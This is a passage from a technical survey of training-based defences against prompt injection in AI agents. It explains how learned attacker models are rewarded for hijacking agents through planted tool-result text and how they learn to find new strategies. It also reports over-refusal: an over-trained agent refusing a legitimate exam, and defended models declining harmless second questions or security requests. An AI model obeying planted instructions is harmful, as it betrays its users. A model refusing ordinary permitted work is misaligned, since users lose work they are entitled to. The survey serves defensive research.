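*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* also trains a model to reason, but starts from the model's own failures. The researchers took 402 tool-using tasks from five platforms, including a hotel booking service and an email sender, and planted instructions in about 38% of the tool results. At each step they sampled three actions from the untrained agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the expert, then wrote a short reflection that restated the user's goal, identified any injection and explained why the correct action was better than what the agent had done.

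In one example, the agent is saving a web article, and a tool result contains an instruction to create a folder in a sensitive system directory. One of the three sampled actions creates the folder, and another asks the user whether to go ahead. The reflection describes both as mistakes, because asking presents the attacker's instruction to the user as a normal part of the task. Asking was the right response to the finance chief's email because the agent did not know whether to trust the sender, but here it already knows that the instruction came from a tool.

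The model learns to write the reflection *C* and then take the correct action *a*, given everything in its context *H*:

*L* = −log *P_θ*(*C* | *H*) − log *P_θ*(*a* | *H*, *C*)

On AgentDojo, the new method cut the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 7.6% to 1.3%, close to Meta-SecAlign's 1.0%. The two defences differed much more under RL-Hammer, an attacker trained separately against each model. On 100 test cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of single-step agent tasks, RL-Hammer's final success rates were 98.5% against the undefended model, 69.5% against Meta-SecAlign and 17.5% against the new method.

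The researchers also trained two reduced versions of the method, this time on Qwen3-8B. The learned attacker's final success rate was 59.5% against the undefended model and 17.0% against the model trained with the full method. Without any reflection, the rate was 60.0%. It was 65.0% when the reflection restated the goal and identified the injection but left out the comparison with the agent's own actions. Training the model to point out the attack therefore gave it no protection against an attacker that adapted.

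This is a reason for caution about ReasAlign, which, like the version that failed, restates the task, identifies the planted instruction and carries on. ReasAlign might do better because it uses different data and a checking model, but its good results against static attacks cannot show whether it does.

The defence depends on the model reasoning when it is in use. With reasoning switched off, the trained Qwen3-8B's AgentDojo rate rose from 1.05% to 14.33%, not far below the untrained model's 16.97%. The trained Qwen models also receive a prompt telling them to look for injections, but the same prompt reduced the untrained model's rate only to 14.75%, so the prompt alone does not explain the trained model's low rate.

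The claim that the method preserves task performance holds for only one of the two models. Llama's benign utility on AgentDojo rose from 27.8% to 37.1%, probably because the training also gave a weak agent practice with tools. Qwen3-8B, which was a better agent to begin with, fell from 60.8% to 51.6%.

### Matching the model's internal state

Models that reason at length are expensive to train on complete answers, because each may run to thousands of tokens. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, avoid this by training on the model's internal activations just before it starts to write. They run a frozen copy of the original model on the clean input and the model in training on the attacked one, then minimise the difference between the two:

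*L* = Σ_*ℓ* Σ_*t* ‖*h_θ*(*x_inj*)[*ℓ*, *t*] − *h_undef*(*x_clean*)[*ℓ*, *t*]‖²

Here *h*[*ℓ*, *t*] is the model's activation at layer *ℓ* and token *t*. The sum covers every layer but only about six tokens. These tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply, and they are the same in both inputs. Extra training on ordinary prompts helps preserve the model's abilities.

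SecPO and activation consistency training both try to make the model treat an attacked input as the undefended model treats the clean one. Unlike SecPO, activation consistency training doesn't need desirable or undesirable answers.

Shah and colleagues compared activation training with output-level training, in which the model learns to imitate the original model's full response to the clean input, including its reasoning. Output-level training is close to StruQ's approach. They trained five reasoning models both ways on the same 500 attacked and 500 ordinary prompts. Both methods reduced the success rate of static attacks to nearly zero on three of the five models. On GPT-OSS-20B, output-level training did better on one static benchmark, where 4.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 29.6% for activation training. It did worse against a learned attacker, with a success rate of 57.4% compared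 with 37.0%.

Activation training was more robust than imitation against the learned attacker on every model except Phi-4-reasoning, where imitation was more robust but damaged performance on clean tasks. Neither method protected Gemma-4-E4B much. Even the 37.0% is high, given that the attacker had only eight attempts per example.

In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, Shah and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with an argument for complying with a harmful request. The model trained by imitation often complied, while the one trained on activations usually still refused. Its refusal seems to be determined before any reasoning begins, unlike the defence in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, which largely disappeared when the reasoning was switched off. The experiment did not test planted instructions, but if the same holds for them, activation training could protect a model even when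 an attacker has swayed its reasoning.

This method also hasn't been tested under an agent's working conditions. Every injection in the study was in a single prompt, and in the adaptive test the attacker's only goal was to make the reply begin with a particular word. An agent reads new tool results at every step and has to use their legitimate content, so matching six tokens at the start of one reply may not be enough to keep it on the user's task.

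## Training the weights: where the attacks come from

Training a model on attacked inputs requires a supply of attacks, and the simplest is a fixed list. *ToolHazard* (2026) applied six predefined attacks to 300 tasks in 60 simulated environments, which gave 1,800 candidates. It kept 1,040 after removing invalid cases and attacks that the agent would not have come across during its task. A model trained on this set would be exposed to only six kinds of attack.

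SecPO's search finds stronger attacks, but it starts over for every example. Developers can instead train a second model to write attacks. This attacker applies what it learns on one task to the next, so it can produce thousands of attacks with a reasonable amount of compute. The successful ones become training data for the agent. The defence then depends on the range of attacks the attacker learns to write, which is often narrow.

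### How an attacker model learns

The trainer gives the attacker a goal, such as getting an agent to forward a financial report to an outside address. The attacker writes several versions of the planted text. For each version, the software inserts the text into a tool result, runs the target agent and gives the attacker a reward of 1 if the agent forwards the report and 0 if it does not.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) explains why the reward should depend on what the agent does. Some jailbreak attacks maximise the probability that the model's reply begins with words of agreement. A planted instruction succeeds only if the agent calls a particular tool with the right details, and an agent can sound willing without doing that. The paper's attacker, AutoInject, succeeded 21.88% of the time against a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, while template attacks never succeeded against it.

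RL-Hammer and PISmith, the two learned attackers that researchers have used most in this work, both compare each attack with the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r* is the attack's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result *A* is called the advantage. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative one less likely.

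Suppose the attacker writes four versions and one works. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful version has an advantage of

(1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73

and each failed version has an advantage of −0.58. If all four work, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all four fail, which is a problem at the start of training, when the attacker may hardly ever succeed. Trainers therefore often begin by having the attacker imitate known attacks.

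The formula also makes it easy for the attacker to get stuck on one method. Suppose it has found a method that usually works. In the next group, three versions use that method and succeed, while the fourth tries something new and fails. The three successes each have an advantage of 0.58 and the new attempt has one of −1.73, so the attacker becomes less likely to experiment. Even when a new method works, it gets no more reward than the old one. Researchers call the result mode collapse, where the model's output shrinks to a few repeated patterns.

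*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the PIPETTE team, shows the effect of this on a defence. It added RL-Hammer's attacks to a training set of fixed templates and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the result. The generated attacks clustered around two familiar templates. The success rate of one type of attack that was absent from training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A search-based attacker could still hijack the agent in 40% of cases.

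The training helped somewhat, as the average success rate over five unseen types of static attack fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. But two of those types were the templates that RL-Hammer's attacks resembled, so the average probably overstates how broad the defence was.

### Training both sides together

Training the defender at the same time as the attacker can keep the attacker from repeating itself. Once the defender learns to resist the method the attacker uses most, that method stops earning rewards.

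*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tries this on jailbreaks with a method called Self-RedTeam. A single model rewrites a request as the attacker, to make it more deceptive, and then answers the rewritten request as the defender. Unlike in ClawdGo, a separate model judges the outcome, and the software hides each role's reasoning from the other.

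Liu and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses:

min_*π_A* max_*π_D* E[*r*(*y_A*, *y_D*)]

where *π_A* and *π_D* are the attacker's and defender's strategies, *y_A* is the attacking prompt, *y_D* is the response and *r* is the judge's score, which is negative for an unsafe response. They prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The argument is short. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so its score at equilibrium cannot be below zero. If some prompt still produced an unsafe response, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the score below zero, so the two sides would not have been at equilibrium.

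The proof covers only what the judge labels unsafe, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is difficult in practice. The proof would also guarantee less for an agent that reads planted instructions, because such an agent can stay safe by abandoning the user's task.

The attacks became more varied. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort them into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic appeared in more than 30%. The defence also improved. On one set of adversarial jailbreaks, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-14B was 74.2% before training, 51.4% after training on fixed attacks and 27.2% after self-play. But adaptive attacks remained a problem. The strongest one Liu and colleagues tried succeeded 76% of the time against the original model and 66% against the version of Self-RedTeam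 they recommend, which also trains on ordinary conversation.

The attacker and defender can be separate models, and their goals need not be exactly opposed. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained two such models in a non-zero-sum game. The researchers based rewards on comparisons between pairs of answers, which they expect to be harder to exploit than a separate score for each answer.

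*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) brought joint training to agents with a method called ARLAS. Its premise is that handwritten attacks are too similar to one another to prepare an agent for new ones. ARLAS trains the defender against earlier versions of the attacker as well as the current one. Otherwise, the defender may forget how to resist a method the attacker has abandoned, and the attacker can then return to it.

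### Keeping past opponents

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps earlier versions of both the attacker and the agent. The attacker can plant text at several points in one task and revise each attempt based on how the agent responded to the last. For example, if a shopping agent ignores the first instruction, the attacker can try another approach in the next tool result.

The defender's reward depends on how the whole task ends:

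| Outcome | Defender's reward |
|---|---|
| Attack fails and user's task completed | 1.0 |
| Attack fails but user's task not completed | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeds, whether or not the user's task is completed | −1.0 |

The attacker receives a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0.05 for a failed attack in the right format. It gains nothing from making the agent abandon its task, so the game is not zero-sum. The defender still loses a little reward by stopping early, which gives it an incentive to keep working.

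Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on 1,187 cases with an attacker that adapts during the task. Comparing the stages separates the effect of joint training from that of what follows it.

| Training | Attack success rate | User's task completed and attack resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on fixed templates | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Joint training, no past opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
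| Joint training with past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then imitation of safe demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Joint training with past opponents lowered the attack success rate by only about five points more than training on fixed templates. Most of the improvement came from the last stage, in which two other models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, carried out tasks while the trained attackers tried to hijack them. Zhang and colleagues kept the runs in which these models finished the task safely, added some successful runs without attacks, and trained the defender to imitate the resulting 5,760 runs.

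The attackers from joint training were still useful because they created the situations that the teachers had to handle. In experiments that held the teachers and the amount of data constant, Zhang and colleagues found separate benefits from starting with the jointly trained defender and from using its attackers to collect the demonstrations. The 0.2% needs some caution because the attacker in the main test had fixed weights. It could revise its text during a task but could not learn over many tasks how to beat the finished defender.

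Researchers are now extending joint training to a wider range of threats. In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker builds whole tasks designed to expose unsafe tool use, across several types of attack. The paper reports better resistance with no loss of general ability.

### Does a more successful attacker train a better defender?

PIPETTE, from He and colleagues, handles repetition differently. Its attacker trains against a frozen copy of the agent, but earns an extra reward for finding new ways to succeed. They designed it after testing the common assumption that an attacker that succeeds more often produces better training data.

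He et al. ran two attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, for 250 training steps each on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark that covers shopping, GitHub and daily errands. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the agent on each generator's successful attacks and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo.

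The test used three attacks that were absent from training. One is ChatInject, a static attack that imitates the markers separating messages in the model's context. The others are the search methods TAP and Genetic, which could make about 250 attempts per task. For each agent, He and colleagues reported the highest of the three attack success rates. Of the two agents trained with reinforcement learning, the one trained on PISmith's attacks was weaker, with an attack success rate of 47.5% compared with 27.5% for the other.

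They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with imitation in place of reinforcement learning. The table shows all the rates as the number of tasks hijacked out of 40 and includes the results for PIPETTE's own attacker.

| Agent and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
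| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only the first difference is large. The others are one or two tasks. Even 19 against 11 could be chance. A simple unpaired test compares the difference between the two rates with its standard error:

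*z* = (0.475 − 0.275) / √(0.375 × 0.625 × 2/40) ≈ 1.85

where 0.375 is the combined rate for both agents. This gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.06, so a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if the two training sets were equally good. Both agents faced the same 40 tasks, so a paired test would suit the data better, but it requires the result for each task. Neither test would account for differences between one training run and another.

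Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* also points out that the tasks were unusually hard. He and colleagues chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore reflect known weak spots, and an average over ordinary tasks would be lower.

PISmith broke twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but the agents trained on PISmith's attacks were not clearly better in any setting. These results support He and colleagues' conclusion that a high attack success rate during training does not guarantee a strong defence. They don't establish that PISmith's attacks make worse training data.

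### One strategy in many wordings

He and colleagues suggest that the larger collection contained many versions of the same few strategies. An attacker might learn to claim that the user's task is already finished, and phrase that claim in thousands of ways. An agent trained on all of them would learn to resist that claim but might remain vulnerable to an attack that disguises the attacker's task as part of the user's workflow.

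Both attackers have safeguards against repetition, but these operate on wording. RL-Hammer can reward attacks whose words or overall meaning differ from others in the group. Its developers found that the attacker could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith encourages random variation in word choice, but less so once its attacks work well.

To measure variety of strategy, PIPETTE first has a language model describe how each successful attack redirects the agent. The description leaves out details of the task, such as names and account numbers. Another model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. PIPETTE then looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all of these vectors, by minimising

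½ ‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α* ‖*Γ*‖₁

The columns of *X* are the vectors for the attacks, the columns of *D* are the basic strategies, and *Γ* records how much of each strategy goes into each attack. The first term measures how far the combinations of strategies are from the original attack vectors. The second penalises using many strategies at once, with *α* setting the size of the penalty. He and colleagues used 32 basic strategies and had a language model write a name and description for each.

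When a new attack arrives, PIPETTE finds the five basic strategies that best match it. A grader, again a language model, rates from 1 to 5 how fully the descriptions of those strategies explain the attack. This rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and called the explainability score, *ES*. A reworded version of an old attack should score near 1, and an attack that uses an unfamiliar strategy should score near 0.

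The attacker's extra reward is

*r_cov* = *s* × (1 − *ES*)

where *s* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A successful attack with an *ES* of 0.25 earns 0.75, while a successful repeat with an *ES* of 1 earns nothing extra. A failed attack also earns nothing, so the attacker cannot collect the reward by writing nonsense. PIPETTE compares this reward with the group average separately from the reward for success, then adds the two results. Otherwise the all-or-nothing success reward could drown out the smaller differences in novelty.

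Every 25 steps, PIPETTE rebuilds its set of strategies, adding attacks that the old set explained poorly and keeping the earlier records. A strategy that was new at the last rebuild therefore stops earning the reward, and the attacker cannot regain it by returning to a strategy it used long ago.

### How much the new reward contributes

He et al. used the same score to check whether the older attackers had stopped finding new strategies. They built a set of strategies from each attacker's successes up to a given point in training, and measured how well that set explained ChatInject attacks. If an attacker keeps discovering strategies that other attacks also use, its score should rise. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith stopped improving early, and PIPETTE reached about 0.60.

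This fits the proposed explanation, but PIPETTE has an advantage on this measure because its attacker trained on rewards from the same kind of score. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgement, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't claim that poor coverage is the only reason for the weaker defences.

Defenders trained on PIPETTE's attacks got the best results in all four settings in the table above. The comparison is not entirely even, though. PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 tasks at each step and the others on four, so over 250 steps it drew 3,000 tasks, while each of the others drew 1,000. Seeing more situations could by itself have led PIPETTE's attacker to more strategies.

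The team's earlier work on RETA includes a cleaner test of an almost identical reward. He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer with and without the reward and divided each run into five phases. They trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase and tested it against ChatInject. With the reward, ChatInject's success rate against these defenders fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last. Without the reward, it rose from 20% to 25%.

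The trends suggest that the reward helps, but the final gap was only five points, and the first defender trained without the reward was already as good as the last one trained with it. Rewarding new strategies is therefore plausibly useful, but the benefit has not yet been measured well. Repeating the PIPETTE comparison with the same number of tasks per step, several training runs and a few hundred test tasks would give a much clearer answer.

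### Checking each action against the user's task

RETA and PIPETTE both use a varied set of attacks. They also train the agent to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves something the user asked for. The second check is harder to get around by rewording an attack, because the attacker cannot change the user's request.

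In RETA's tests on Qwen3-4B, the Genetic attack succeeded on 57.5% of the selected tasks against the untrained agent and on 50.0% after reinforcement learning on static attacks alone. Most of the improvement came with the change to varied attacks, which lowered the success rate to 17.5%. Adding the checks and separate rewards for security and for completing the user's task lowered it to 7.5%.

Six adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 2.92% against RETA and 12.5% against Meta-SecAlign. The tradeoff for RETA's agent was lower utility under attack, at 55.8% compared with 69.2%.

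He and colleagues examined the remaining successful attacks and found that the agent sometimes identified an instruction as untrusted but carried it out anyway. RETA's rewards for security and task completion are based only on the finished run, so they don't indicate which step was wrong. An agent that analyses the attack correctly but still sends the document gets the same security score as one that never noticed the attack.

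### Scoring individual tokens

PIPETTE adds a reward for each token the agent writes. It relies on knowing which words in the tool result the attacker planted, information that the trainer has and a deployed agent does not.

The agent first acts without any help. The software then takes the tokens it wrote and has the same model calculate how likely each one would have been under two different hints. One hint quotes the planted text and tells the model to ignore it, and the other quotes the same text and tells the model to follow it. The token's reward is

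*r_tok* = log [*π_θ*(token | context, "ignore" hint) / *π_θ*(token | context, "follow" hint)]

where the context includes the tokens already written. A positive value means that the token fits an agent working for the user, and a negative value means that it fits an agent working for the attacker. Using two hints in the same format helps to cancel any effect of simply adding a hint.

When the inbox assistant meets an instruction to send a document, a token that begins the summary might have a probability of 0.6 under the first hint and 0.1 under the second. Its reward is the log of the ratio, log 6, or about 1.8. A token that begins a search for the document might have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.5, which gives about −3.2. PIPETTE subtracts the batch average from each reward, limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the advantage for the whole run. If the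 batch average is zero and the run's advantage is −0.58, the summary token ends up at about −0.40 and the search token at −0.78. Training still discourages both tokens because the run was poor, but it more strongly discourages the search token, which served the attacker.

He and colleagues measured what each part of the defender's training added, using Qwen3-4B and PIPETTE's attacks throughout.

| Training | ChatInject success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
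|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the whole run | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the two checks and token rewards | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

Training with only the reward for the whole run was enough to stop most of the attacks. The checks mainly helped the agent finish the user's task when an attack was present, and the token rewards mainly helped it do so when there was none. That last gain, from 60.8% to 65.0% in benign utility, is only four of 97 tasks.

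### PIPETTE against attackers that adapt

He and colleagues ran TAP and Genetic against the finished agents on the same 40 AgentDojo tasks. They compared each agent with another trained defence for the same model. For GPT-OSS-20B, the other defence was OpenAI's own training in the instruction hierarchy.

| Model | Defence | TAP success rate | Genetic success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
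| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The improvements on the two larger models are too big to be due to chance. Genetic hijacked GPT-OSS-20B on 37 of the 40 tasks before PIPETTE's training and on four afterwards. For Llama, the comparison is one hijacked task with PIPETTE against five with Meta-SecAlign, which is much weaker evidence.

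PIPETTE had little effect on ordinary work. Benign utility fell from 93.8% to 92.8% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 50.5% to 49.5% for GPT-OSS-20B. The drop was larger under attack, where Qwen3.6-27B completed 90.0% of users' tasks against Genetic, down from 97.5%.

A more determined attacker would probably do better. The model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and its prompts contained nothing about how PIPETTE works. An attacker who knew about the two checks could focus on making a harmful action look like part of the user's request. The test tasks were also partly familiar to the agents. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, so the two share tools for email, banking and files. Some of the attackers' goals are also similar, such as transferring money to an account the attacker controls.

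### Repeating the cycle

PIPETTE attacks the original agent and trains it only once, so it cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only in the trained agent. Companies that run public agents have reason to repeat the process, because attackers will keep attacking whatever version is in use. He et al. cite OpenAI's work on its Atlas browser and Google's on Gemini as industrial examples of pairing automated attacks with adversarial training. They also list OpenAI's work among the projects that use reinforcement learning to generate attacks. In its 2025 account, OpenAI describes its hardening of Atlas as continuous.

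GPT-Red is a more recent system by Eric Wallace and others. According to Zhang and colleagues, its attacker tests planted text on a defender and refines it before settling on a final version. The attacker trains against several defenders in many environments, and later rounds of defensive training use its attacks.

Each round of training makes the next one harder to start. He et al. expect that an attacker starting from scratch against a PIPETTE-trained agent might succeed too rarely to learn, because when every attack in a group fails, the advantages are all zero. Training against several defenders of different strengths, as GPT-Red does, could help, since some attacks would still succeed against the weaker ones. Training CoER's attacker against past opponents could help in the same way.

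Developers who repeat the cycle also need to know whether the latest round found anything new. The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of this, since an attacker can produce thousands from one strategy. Help Net Security suggests that buyers ask how many distinct techniques the testing covered, how well the agent withstood hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work.

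## Keeping the agent from suspecting everything

An agent trained to look for attacks may become over-suspicious and see them in harmless text. After 63 training sessions, ClawdGo's agent mistook an outside assessment for an attack and refused it, which left it with a score of 30 out of 160. Li and colleagues blame over-training.

Judging by the session count, this was probably the agent that had just given itself an average of 96.9, but Li and colleagues don't say so. The faulty "random" run lasted just as long, and its agent ended on 90.4.

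The test, Clawvard, is an online exam with 16 questions on subjects such as reasoning, memory and tool use. According to ClawHub's *Clawvard*, the agent sends its name and model to an outside server, then submits its answers two at a time. At the end it fetches a token linked to its owner's account, saves it permanently and gives the owner a fixed message with a registration link. An agent that had practised supply-chain attacks and credential misuse had some reason to hesitate. In an automated review on 1 May 2026, ClawHub marked the token step as a concern and recommended asking for the owner's explicit consent. Clawvard's own listing requires the user's permission both to start the exam and to save the token. These pages are probably later than the test, so the agent may have seen a different version.

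A better-calibrated agent would have taken the exam and asked its owner about the token. But this was one refusal by one agent. Li and colleagues report no score for an untrained agent on the same exam, so they can't show that training caused the refusal.

### How much training is too much?

Li and colleagues call the general difficulty the Security Awareness Calibration Problem. They let *τ* stand for the intensity of training. Recall, *R*(*τ*), is the share of real threats that the agent flags, and precision, *P*(*τ*), is the share of its flags that are real threats. In their account, recall never falls as training increases, while precision drops after a certain point because the agent becomes hyper-vigilant. The best amount of training is then

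*τ** = arg max_*τ* *F*₁(*τ*)

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *F*₁ is a standard average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. They expect *τ** to differ between deployments. They have not measured either curve, and the refused exam is their main evidence.

The assumption about recall is also untested, and there are reasons to doubt it. When He and colleagues trained an agent on a narrow set of generated attacks, one unfamiliar type of attack succeeded more often. Another risk is that ClawdGo keeps at most ten rules, so a new rule may displace an old one that still matters.

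Training can make an agent better at telling attacks from honest text, which improves precision and recall together. PIPETTE's training stopped most attacks on Qwen3-4B while benign utility rose slightly. Li and colleagues also write that more training data cannot resolve the tension, which would be true if training only made the agent quicker to raise an alarm.

ClawdGo's drills cannot be used to find *τ** because every drill contains an attack. Precision is therefore always 100%, and an agent that flagged everything it read would have a perfect *F*₁ of 1.

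### When attacks are rare

Most of what a working agent reads is harmless. Suppose two agents each read 10,000 documents, 10 of which contain attacks. Agent A is the more suspicious one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks caught | 99% | 90% |
| Share of harmless documents flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacks caught, on average | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| False alarms, on average | 99.9 | 10.0 |
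| Precision | 9% | 47% |
| *F*₁ | 0.17 | 0.62 |

Agent A flags only 1% of harmless documents, but about ten of every eleven alarms it raises are false because harmless documents outnumber attacks by almost a thousand to one. Agent B has a much higher *F*₁ score.

But *F*₁ takes no account of what each mistake costs. Let *c_m* be the cost of a missed attack and *c_f* the cost of a false alarm. Agent A misses 0.1 attacks on average and agent B misses 1, so A is the better choice if

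0.1*c_m* + 99.9*c_f* < 1.0*c_m* + 10.0*c_f*

which simplifies to

*c_m* > 100*c_f*

approximately. In the earlier example of the finance chief's email, a fraud would cost $50,000 and a check $50, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, so the company should choose agent A. For an agent that only summarises newsletters, a missed attack might mean one misleading summary, and B would be the better choice. A trainer who maximised *F*₁ would pick B for both jobs. The better target is the lowest expected cost, which requires an estimate of how common attacks are and what each kind of mistake costs.

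False alarms also accumulate within a task. If an agent abandons an inbox summary at the first email it suspects, and its errors on different emails are independent, the chance that it abandons a clean inbox of 30 emails is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

for agent A, and about 3% for agent B.

Liu (2026) measured this effect for external filters in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. He replayed the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks present, which gave 339 harmless tool results. One widely used filter, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of them. Because most tasks involve several tool results, those false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another filter, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. A trained agent may make different mistakes from a filter, but it will also fail to finish harmless tasks if it stops whenever something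 looks wrong.

### Position, words and topics

A model can learn to reject inputs because of features that its training attacks happen to share. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from ClawdGo's, looked for this in Llama 3 and Mistral models defended with StruQ and SecAlign. They suspected that the training attacks came late in the prompt, repeated certain words and covered few topics, and they tested each feature with harmless inputs only.

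To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked the model to answer both. The table shows how often the defended models gave no usable answer to questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

| Model and defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
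| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama results are weaker evidence against the two defences than they appear, because the prompt for those models put the second question in the role reserved for untrusted data, where both defences train a model to ignore requests. A model that skipped the question was following its training, although the system prompt had asked for both answers. The Mistral prompt is the fairer test because it put both questions in the user's own message, and the effect there is just as large.

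The published figures for the undefended models are a poor control for this experiment because they come from questions asked one at a time. In a follow-up that allowed a proper comparison, using 173 sets of five questions, the undefended Mistral model kept answering, while the StruQ version's response rate fell sharply from the second question onwards.

The study counts a response as a refusal whenever the researchers could not extract an answer from it. A model that answered the first question and then stopped would count, whether or not it suspected anything. Whether it did matters for explaining the failure, but the user gets no answer either way.

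The evidence on single words is weaker. The researchers had the models classify 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks, as injections or not. The undefended Llama model wrongly flagged 8, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. For Mistral, the numbers were 3, 17 and 0. The defences therefore increased false positives in three of the four cases and eliminated them in the fourth. The study did not check whether the models would have refused the same prompts in ordinary use, where the task is to carry out a prompt rather than judge it.

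The paper's claim that one such word can increase false refusals by up to 50% comes from an external filter, LakeraGuard, which flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of those with three attack words. Removing the words lowered the second figure only to 47.7%, so something else about the prompts caused most of the false alarms. ProtectAI's filter depended more on the words, since removing them cut its false alarms from 53.9% to 23.8%.

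Other filters handle such words better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which uses the same collection of prompts, the Granite filter's false alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one attack word to 10.6% with three, but two other filters raised no false alarms. ClawdGo's own add-on seems to have set off a false alarm of this type when a scanner on ClawHub warned that it contained an exposed secret, apparently because of a mock lesson about not publishing secrets.

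The claim about unfamiliar topics has little independent support. In the study, the defended models' average accuracy fell on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, for example from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. But five of the six published averages match the results of the two-question experiment, so unanswered second questions could account for much of the drop. The researchers also give no comparison with familiar topics. Of the three effects, only position has strong evidence, and that evidence comes from older defences on single prompts without tools.

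### Defenders whose requests sound like attacks

People who defend computer systems need to discuss attacks. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. ClawdGo's developers describe their calibration problem as an extension of this refusal problem to agent training.

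The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The researchers sorted real requests by keyword and did not write matched pairs, so the requests with attack words may also have asked for riskier things, although the paper calls the two groups semantically equivalent. In the paper's example, a student wants a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, and a cautious person might hesitate over that too.

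Vocabulary only partly explains the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict refusals. Attack words and statements of authorisation predicted them barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.572, while a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests because they broadly resembled harmful ones.

More surprisingly, they refused 21.8% of requests in which the student claimed authorisation, for instance by mentioning the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers had the claim removed from such requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This suggests that the claim itself may have caused some refusals, but the rewriting sometimes changed other details, and the researchers don't report what happened when they submitted the original requests again.

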